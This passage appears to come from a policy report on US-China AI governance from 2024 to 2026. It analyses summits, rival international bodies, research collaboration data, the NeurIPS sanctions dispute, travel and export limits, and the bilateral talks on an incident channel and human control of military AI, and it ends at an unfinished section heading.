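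The United States rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, when it signed a non-binding declaration with more than 80 other countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk. Only one of the declaration's seven themes is "secure and trusted AI"; the others include economic growth, AI for science and wider access to AI resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, welcomed the summit's change of name from "safety" to "impact". He also complained that too many international meetings, such as the UN's Global Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", the Daily Tribune (2026), a Philippine newspaper, reported.

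The United States seems to have signed because the text required so little of it, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress. At the same summit Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal international bodies.

China also signed the summit's declaration on global cooperation, but TIME found that it was "all but absent" from the event, which was hosted by its strategic rival, India. On the sidelines that same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply of computer chips. Fortune (2026) describes the group as an alliance to counter Chinese AI efforts.

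In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the organization's president, Tino Cuéllar, defends the summits against the charge that nobody enforces their declarations. He cites the eradication of smallpox, cuts in nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as successes that looked messy while they were under way. The ozone case partly supports him, because governments signed a general convention in 1985 and added binding cuts only two years later. But the Montreal Protocol set dates for reducing particular chemicals, while the AI summits have moved away from anything that specific.

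The Bletchley summit's main products were the International AI Safety Report and the first safety institutes, and both continue today. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. Some leading developers already had plans before Seoul, so the summit probably did more to spread the practice than to start it.

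### Rival organisations

China is building its own international AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a meeting of Pacific leaders that the Americans skipped. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to help other countries build their own AI industries, and contrasts it with what it portrays as an exclusive club.

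Participants in the July forum noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined the organisation, which they described as mainly about appearances and lacking clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than by diplomacy.

They had similar doubts about Pax Silica, which has no public work plan. It had grown to 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models. Several participants feared that the two organisations would together encourage governments to see AI policy as a choice between two camps.

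Neither organisation does much to bring Americans and Chinese together. Both give their sponsors a way to compete for partners, one by offering secure chip supplies and the other by offering technology and training. Official networks can therefore become part of the competition between states instead of restraining it.

### One venue or many

Political scientists call it "forum shopping" when a government chooses the international body most likely to give it what it wants. This becomes easier as the number of bodies grows. A government that dislikes safety tests can join a body that discusses supply chains or training courses, and tell its critics it is cooperating.

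The positions of the two rivals in 2026 fit this description fairly well.

| Venue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Commented on drafts but did not back the final text | Nominated a member of the advisory panel |
| Network of safety institutes | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against it | Supported it and asked for a focus on capacity-building |
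| New Delhi summit | Took part and signed | Signed but largely stayed away |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founder |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Not a member |

But more venues also make it less likely that contact will stop altogether. The United States declined to back the Safety Report, but it was still a member of the safety institutes' network at the time, and it later sent an adviser to the UN Dialogue. If there had been only one venue, leaving it would have ended American participation.

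The size of this benefit depends on whether venues fail for the same reasons. Suppose that three venues could each bring American and Chinese officials together in a given year. Each has a 90% chance of doing so in a good year and a 20% chance in a bad year, and half of all years are bad. A single venue would then succeed 55% of the time. If the three failed for unrelated reasons, at least one would succeed in 91% of years. Because bad relations make all three more likely to fail in the same year, the figure is 74%. Having three venues instead of one would still raise the chance of contact in a bad year from 20% to 49%. The extra venues would add nothing if a president forbade officials to meet the other side anywhere.

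Forum shopping probably does not explain the American refusals. Kratsios objects to global governance of AI in general, so his government would probably have rejected the UN panel even without Pax Silica. The theory is more convincing for countries without advanced AI, which can compare what Washington and Beijing offer and join either side's organisation, or both.

Overlapping meetings and projects also waste effort. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7, the UN and China all held large meetings that dealt with AI, and a small country with three AI specialists cannot send them to every such meeting. Even UN agencies rarely work together on AI. At the Global Dialogue, UNESCO's representative said that UN bodies were running 623 projects to build countries' AI capacity and that only 87 of them involved more than one UN body, according to an automatic transcript in the United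 Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

Keeping several venues seems better than merging them, provided that at least one includes both the United States and China and deals with safety. The UN comes closest, but the US government opposes its panel and most governments want to discuss subjects other than safety. Participants in the July forum doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

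## Shared online platforms and research ties

Most AI researchers in China and the United States will never attend a dialogue or a summit, but many read and build on each other's work every week, mainly through websites where anyone can post papers, code or models. If contact can restrain the two countries, this regular exchange might restrain them more than a few meetings a year.

### Two kinds of platform

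"Online platform" can mean two kinds of place, and a rival learns different things from each. The first is where researchers share work, such as a preprint server, which posts papers before journals review them, or a repository of code and models. The second is where officials and experts confer, such as a video meeting or a messaging group.

| Platform | What a rival can learn | How soon |
|---|---|---|
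| Preprint servers | Methods and results that the authors chose to publish | Within days of posting |
| Code and model repositories | What a released model can do | Within hours of release |
| Conference review sites | Which ideas specialists take seriously, and their objections | Months after the work |
| Incident databases | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | Weeks or months after the failure |
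| Expert portals | Policies and statistics that governments already publish | Months |
| Video meetings | What the other side's delegates say | At once, for those in the meeting |
| Diplomats' messaging groups | Positions that are still changing | Within minutes, for members |

The sharing platforms show what a rival has released but very little of what it is building. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, 80 were released without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models.

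The openness is also uneven. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. An American laboratory can therefore test its own copy for weeks to learn whether the model can write malicious software, while a Chinese laboratory testing a closed American model can at best send it questions and study the replies.

Shared online platforms would hardly help to expose cheating, because a state that broke a promise to stop training larger AI models would not upload the results. They do help each side judge how close the race is, and in theoretical models of AI races, that knowledge can make the race either calmer or more dangerous.

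### Counting joint papers

Joint papers are the easiest research tie to count, but the counts seem to contradict each other. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report figures from alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers. AlphaXiv found that Americans and Chinese have done joint research more often than people from any other two countries since 2018. Microsoft alone shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers.

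Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, studied 1.4 million papers published between 2000 and 2025 in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. They call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also finds a turning point in 2019 across critical technologies in general. This decline is compatible with the partnership still being the world's largest.

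Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined whether American and Chinese researchers work together as much as one would expect from how much each country publishes. They took almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database, and compared the real pattern of joint papers with random patterns in which each country kept roughly its own total. The number of US-Chinese papers grew, but it fell further behind the number expected from the random patterns.

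An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the number of international papers doubles for American researchers, grows tenfold for Chinese researchers and grows fourfold for the whole world. If researchers all picked partners at random, joint US-Chinese papers would grow roughly fivefold (2 × 10 ÷ 4). If these papers only tripled, a simple count would still show rapid growth, but Gallo and colleagues would see the two countries as holding back because the increase fell short of fivefold.

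A tie counted as significant if it was at least two standard deviations stronger than expected by chance. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States. France, Canada and Japan moved closer to both the United States and China, so their researchers may be well placed to pass news between the two.

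The dependence has also become less equal. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 papers up to 2021, finds that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017. The trends differ because both shares count the same joint papers, but China's total output grew faster. By 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, Britain and the EU combined, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). China was the top partner of all three and relied less on each of them than they did on China.

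Data that end in 2021 don't cover the years since ChatGPT's release. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which extends to 2024, finds that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell after 2020. It links the fall to less collaboration between American and Chinese researchers, which it attributes to rivalry between their governments. But the pandemic closed borders at the start of the same period and probably explains some of the fall.

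None of these figures measures how far one government trusts the other, and the number of US-Chinese papers can change without either government changing its opinion. The number rises when a Chinese student finishes a doctorate in California, takes a job in Beijing and keeps writing papers with her old supervisor. A paper by two Microsoft employees who work in different countries may also add to it. The number falls when a professor stops answering emails from China because he fears an investigation, even if he trusts his colleague there completely. It may also fall because Chinese researchers can now find good partners at home.

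Citations are also a poor measure of trust, but they give some idea of who is paying attention to whose work. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers science in general, finds that Chinese researchers cite American work far more than Americans cite Chinese work. Americans may therefore be missing much of what China publishes openly, which they could read with little effort.

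### Models and people that cross the border

It is harder to count how many Americans use Chinese models. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, write that many American start-ups build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen because they are good and cheap, but give no figures. Download counts would be of limited help, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or download it again every time it runs an automated test.

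The numbers on researchers' movement are better, but they need careful interpretation. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better guide to how many researchers leave the United States than the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), which seems to point the other way. The Hoover paper finds that 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so a list of its authors is bound to contain many people who went back and few who stayed abroad.

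A growing share of AI researchers educated in China are staying there. In 2019, 37% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked or studied there. By 2025, nearly 70% of such researchers had stayed in China, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The two samples may not be exactly comparable, but the change is large. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but its data leave out talent in China, so they mostly describe arrivals from elsewhere.

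Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Many of China's next senior AI scientists may therefore know hardly any Americans. This could matter for dialogues in ten or twenty years, because Soviet physicists took arguments about missile defence more seriously from Americans they knew.

### Does dependence restrain states or arm them?

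The idea that interdependence restrains rivals draws heavily on *Power and Interdependence* (1977), in which the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described how trade, travel and contact between people outside government entangle states. Zhang (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that neither country can fully cut itself off from the other without seriously harming both countries and the world economy.

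Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a more pessimistic account in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks often have a few hubs that nearly everybody uses, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut a rival off. The standard example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, makes a similar argument about science, warning that the United States will see less new research if China becomes the central hub.

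The accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose that cutting a tie costs the rival r and the state that cuts it c, and that the state values each unit of harm to its rival at w units of its own welfare. Cutting the tie pays if

w × r > c.

If excluding Chinese researchers from a conference would harm China by 3 units and the United States by 2, the American government gains from doing it once w, the weight it gives China's loss relative to its own, exceeds 0.67. If each would lose 2, w must exceed 1, so the government would have to care more about hurting China than about helping itself. Equal dependence therefore restrains all but the most hostile states, but a state that needs the tie less than its rival does can gain from cutting it even when it is less hostile. Keohane and Nye themselves argued that unequal dependence is a source of power.

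China can protect itself by building its own conference. If it then lost only 1 from exclusion, the United States would no longer gain from excluding it unless w exceeded 2. But China would also lose less by walking out, so it would have less reason for restraint.

Nobody can recall a model that a million people have downloaded from a repository, whereas conference organizers can exclude people every year. A government that wants power over foreign users therefore has to withhold the next version or persuade them to use the model through a website that it can switch off.

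| | If mutual cost restrains states | If control of hubs arms them |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Exclusions are rare and short | The host country's law decides who may take part, and those at risk build alternatives |
| Model repositories | Governments leave models open because developers and users both gain | Governments prepare to withhold new models once foreigners rely on them |

### The NeurIPS dispute

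The foundation that runs the AI conference NeurIPS is based in San Diego, but at the 2025 conference Chinese researchers presented more papers than Americans, and Tsinghua University overtook Google as the largest contributor. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook saying that they would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that includes dozens of Chinese organisations. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among those affected, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

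Within days, senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, as Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

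Four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers backed down. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said the link covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* confirms that the organisers changed both the link and the wording.

The quick reversal fits the theory of mutual cost, since a leading AI conference without Chinese papers would be much less useful to everyone. The ban itself fits Farrell and Newman's account better, although nobody was deliberately using the hub as a weapon. No American official had asked for the ban, but the existence of the sanctions and a mistake about what they required were enough to shut out some of China's largest technology companies.

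Later events also support them. According to The Wire China, CAST withdrew funding for Chinese scientists to attend NeurIPS and, even after the apology, refused to count papers accepted there in 2026 as academic achievements. A scientist who helps to run a Chinese AI conference said CAST and other national bodies had asked organisers in China how they could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always let their future depend on rules that others had made.

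But many Chinese researchers would rather keep the tie. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of another leading conference, IJCAI, but Chinese authors still submitted more papers to its 2026 meeting than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Trouble getting visas kept many of them away.

The conferences also involve competition for researchers. Companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS in 2025, where they hoped to persuade Chinese graduates of American universities to return to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

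### Limits on travel

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to travel, though the American restrictions began earlier. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, actual and proposed limits on student visas from 2018 onward left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Metz and Tan report that some are now afraid to leave the United States in case officials will not let them back in.

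The fear affects Americans as well. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said everyone overreacts to be on the safe side. If that is right, a vague rule may prevent more contact than a strict one, because people have to guess what it forbids.

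Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. The story relies on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*), but it is consistent with earlier warnings against visiting the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives the reported reasons for those warnings: researchers might leak technical secrets, American companies might acquire valuable technology, and Washington might detain executives as bargaining chips.

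Chinese officials seem to see their own experts as a vulnerability, which would surprise someone who expects states to protect research ties because both sides lose when they are cut. Limits on experts' travel also make unofficial dialogues less useful. The delegates who met in Beijing in October 2025 wanted AI companies to join them, but a DeepSeek engineer may now need permission to attend a meeting in Geneva, and officials are unlikely to give it to someone they expect to speak candidly.

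The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018, just before joint AI papers peaked, so a research partnership near its strongest did not prevent it. This timing suggests that politics affected research ties more than the reverse. The ties may still have restrained the government somewhat, but nobody knows how much harsher the restrictions would have been if American universities and companies had depended less on Chinese researchers.

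### Limits on models

China's government has also been deciding how freely its companies may give their models away. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage openness and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into the remark, because Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable.

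In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents. Days later an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual".

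According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover transferring a Chinese model itself or installing it on servers abroad, but not foreigners’ use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

The rule alone doesn't show what Beijing intends. A government that wanted to turn foreign dependence into power would adopt this rule, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can see what users type and cut them off, while an American start-up with a downloaded copy can ignore Beijing. But a government that only wanted to protect valuable technology while its companies earned money abroad might adopt the same rule.

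The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing the release of open AI models while making clear that it can stop it. The prospect of losses on both sides could explain why the models are still available, since Chinese developers would lose users and influence by withdrawing them, but it doesn't easily explain why the government wants the power to cut off access. American limits on selling advanced chips to China similarly use control over supply as leverage, and they give Beijing a reason to seek leverage of its own.

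### Diplomats online

Rebecca Adler-Nissen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, has studied how diplomats use social media and messaging. The European Research Council's *Hashtags and handshakes* (2026) describes her finding that diplomats feel pressure to be first with the news, to be visible and to claim credit, all of which can get in the way of confidential bargaining.

Her team collected pictures that about 7,000 diplomats had posted. The pictures showed the same flags, meeting rooms and handshakes, and nearly all conveyed peace and progress, even when the diplomats' countries were in conflict. She observes that if the president of the European Council has not posted about a meeting, it is almost as if the meeting had not happened. Such a post confirms that people met, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of what they agreed, since diplomats would post much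 the same picture after a failure.

Leaks can do more harm than empty posts. When details of European talks on sanctions leaked, some of the Russians on the list had time to change their travel plans and prepare in other ways. Similarly, if companies heard that two governments were discussing a limit on very large AI training runs, they might rush to start theirs before the limit took effect.

Messaging groups make leaks more likely because adding people is so easy. If each member has a 1% chance of passing on a sensitive proposal, it will leak from a group of 10 about 10% of the time and from a group of 50 about 40% of the time. A diplomat who expects that will keep her tentative ideas for a private conversation. Video calls carry risks too. During the pandemic, the Dutch defence minister accidentally revealed online how to get into a secure meeting.

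Speed is still valuable in an emergency. If an American AI system malfunctioned and disrupted a Chinese port, a message within minutes might prevent retaliation that an apology a week later could not undo. Speed helps less with a complicated bargain, because negotiators need time to consult their ministries.

There is no well-documented case of governments bargaining over an AI agreement on an online platform, though experts and officials do discuss AI there. Digital Watch's *WS #453 Leveraging Tech Science Diplomacy for Digital Cooperation* (2025) records an hour-long session, held partly online, in which a former Estonian ambassador, academics and others discussed subjects such as Colombia's AI policy. Anyone can read the full transcript, so the session would have been a poor place to suggest a concession. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue also met online during the pandemic, but those meetings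 were unofficial.

Officials may well settle the wording of AI agreements by email or encrypted message between meetings. Adler-Nissen says early findings suggest that some civil servants and technical staff cooperate on AI away from the public rivalry. Outsiders would struggle to tell how much bargaining goes on there, because those involved have good reason to keep it private.

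## What states did: US-China AI talks and competitive policy, 2024 to 2026

Contact between experts restrains rival states only if it eventually changes what one of them builds, tests or withholds. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since May 2024, and the two presidents met three times in 2026. Both governments published many of their competitive policies over the same period, so what they said to each other can be compared with what they did.

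### What would count as restraint

It is easy to find signs of restraint once one knows how events turned out, so it helps to choose the tests first. Any of the following would be evidence that competition had become more moderate:

- A government or company delayed a system, or tested it for longer, because the rival was doing the same or had warned of a danger.
- The two governments accepted a limit that ruled out something at least one of them was planning.
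- One government warned the other about a serious AI incident, and the other acted on the warning.
- Progress in talks about AI led one government to relax its controls on chips, models or researchers.

Joint statements, promises to meet again and plans for a crisis line count only as talk, because two governments can produce all of them while competing as hard as before. They can still be useful, since a crisis line must be set up before anyone can use it.

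Some of these tests are easier to apply than others. Outsiders would easily notice a relaxed export control because governments publish their controls, but they could miss a company's decision to spend an extra month on testing, since companies seldom explain such delays. However, a government may relax a control to sell more chips or buy more minerals, rather than because of the networks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

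Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the two governments described this agreement differently. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems, while China's vaguer statement listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics. Neither government gave details of the form or substance of the talks.

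American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as a "cooperation pillar", much like earlier climate talks, that would help steady the whole relationship.

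The Americans, then, wanted the meeting to deal with particular dangers, while the Chinese saw holding it as already part of the success. This helps explain why the talks seemed badly prepared to Ryan Hass of Brookings. Afterwards the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that the talks made no meaningful progress.

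The presidents made the only US-China agreement on AI in 2024. In Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

The statement was narrow. It did not define control, provide a way to verify it, or cover the systems that warn of an attack. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with full control of the decision could still order a launch. As far as outsiders know, neither government was planning to let a machine decide, so the statement ruled out nothing either intended to do. By the tests above it was talk, though it gave later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

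### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump's administration held no official dialogue on AI with China in 2025. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese announcement gave no date, and the American government at first made no similar announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

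Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Li called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese account did not mention the proposal.

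For several days it was unclear whether China would accept. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House announced one late that night (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). Its two main terms were a regular dialogue, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the next day, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

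The governments did not agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so it is uncertain whether the arrangement covers, for example, an ordinary model that hacks a bank. Experts from both countries had spent years on shared definitions in unofficial talks, but the governments' wording shows little sign of that work.

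Bessent described the agenda for the next round in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the countries would keep competing, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its public statement, China had promised only to discuss risks and benefits.

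### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article mentions no agreement about military AI.

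Bessent has described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack by 500 drones that chose their own targets, it would satisfy the second version but violate the first, because no human would be involved in choosing the targets. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

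Both armed forces are developing weapons that can act with little supervision, so the broader version, if binding, would be the first real limit to come out of the talks. But the only public evidence for it is an interview with one American official. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on safety management, which appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview.

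It is also unclear whether the round of the dialogue due that month took place. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. In his interview, Bessent did not mention a separate session between officials, and the results he announced came from the presidents.

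### Competition over the same months

The official talks had no visible effect on competition over chips. On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden announced that the United States would double its tariff on Chinese semiconductors. Sixteen days after the Lima statement, his administration restricted sales of the advanced memory that AI chips need and put 140 more companies and other organisations on a trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of several minerals used in electronics.

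| Period | Talks about AI | Competitive policy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official talks, in Geneva | The US raises chip tariffs; China sets up a chip fund of about $47 billion |
| November and December 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | The US tightens chip controls; China bans some mineral exports |
| 2025 | No official AI dialogue | The US adopts a plan for AI dominance, then allows sales of a better chip to China |
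| May 2026 | Agreement to resume talks | The two sides leave chip controls undiscussed |
| September 2026 | Agreement on an incident channel | The US keeps chip controls out of the talks |
| October and November 2026 | Pledge on military AI, according to Bessent | China proposes controls on exporting AI; the US restricts access to chips abroad |

The November 2026 restrictions are the most revealing because the United States announced them three days before the presidents met. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier controls by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, data centres anywhere need an American licence to provide large amounts of this computing power to companies headquartered in China. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that exporters also need licences to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand,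 Indonesia or Brazil.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Bessent's department was leading the talks on shared risks while it helped write new limits on China's computing power. He saw no contradiction, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

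The talks probably did not cause the tightening either. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had failed to stop chip smuggling, and Reuters notes that Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before he meets Xi. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The Commerce Department said these companies did not pose the same security threat, though a wish to protect the summit might also explain the exemption.

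The United States did relax one control. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed. His administration had not yet held official AI talks with China, so such talks could not have prompted the decision. The first talks were in September 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* links the relaxation to an easing of the trade war, in which China also suspended controls on rare earths.

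Chinese companies have since ordered few H200s. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips. A government has good reason not to become more dependent on a rival it expects to cut off supplies, even when that rival offers to sell.

The two countries also competed through national strategies, spending and military plans. In July 2025 the United States published a plan to win the AI race. Earlier that year, OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House that they would invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. China adopted a plan in August 2025 to spread AI through most of its economy by 2030. In January 2026 the Pentagon told the American armed forces to become "AI-first", and "intelligentised" warfare has been a goal of Chinese military doctrine for years. Neither government has announced that it changed its strategy, spending or military plans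 because of something it learned in the talks.

When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As of December 2026, neither country was publicly known to have delayed a system, sent an alert or relaxed a control because of these talks.

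The talks have, however, become harder to break off. China suspended several military and other dialogues in 2022 after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. In November 2026 it condemned the new chip rule and threatened countermeasures, but two days later Xi still met Trump at the airport and discussed AI with him. Each government can now expect to hear from the other within months even during a dispute, which makes negotiation more predictable. But Xi may have gone ahead with the meeting mainly to protect the trade truce.

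### Where the nuclear statement came from

The origins of the American position in the nuclear statement are fairly easy to trace. In January 2021 the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that nuclear powers agree to keep strict human control over launch decisions. Two months later an AI commission created by Congress advised the government to affirm this policy and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Horowitz went to work on emerging technology at the Pentagon in 2022. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment publicly that year, and in May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, an American official invited China and Russia to do the same.

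The dates, the wording and Horowitz's move into government all fit the theory that experts' ideas reach officials. But the three governments described human control as their long-standing policy, so the experts did not have to persuade them of it. The experts may have helped turn an existing practice into something to ask of China. Most of this happened in Washington. Adler similarly found that the American part of the community behind the ABM Treaty mattered more than the international part.

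China's agreement is harder to explain. Chinese experts on military AI had been meeting Americans unofficially for five years, and some of them briefed their government. They could have explained what the Americans meant by human control and assured officials that the phrase was not a trap, but the public record does not show whether they did.

China also had little reason to refuse. Its leaders have always kept tight control of nuclear weapons and would be unlikely to want a machine or a general to decide whether to use them. The statement required no inspections, and China gave up nothing by agreeing to it. It also gave Xi a friendly result at his last meeting with Biden, who had two months left in office. China could have agreed for these reasons alone. The American government had been openly asking for the commitment, so it would probably have raised the subject even without any unofficial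 dialogue.

If the unofficial meetings did help, they probably did so by speeding up approval. Chinese officials who already knew the phrase could approve it in weeks instead of sending it out for months of study. That would have contributed to the negotiation, but it would not show that the meetings restrained anyone.

### Where the incident channel came from

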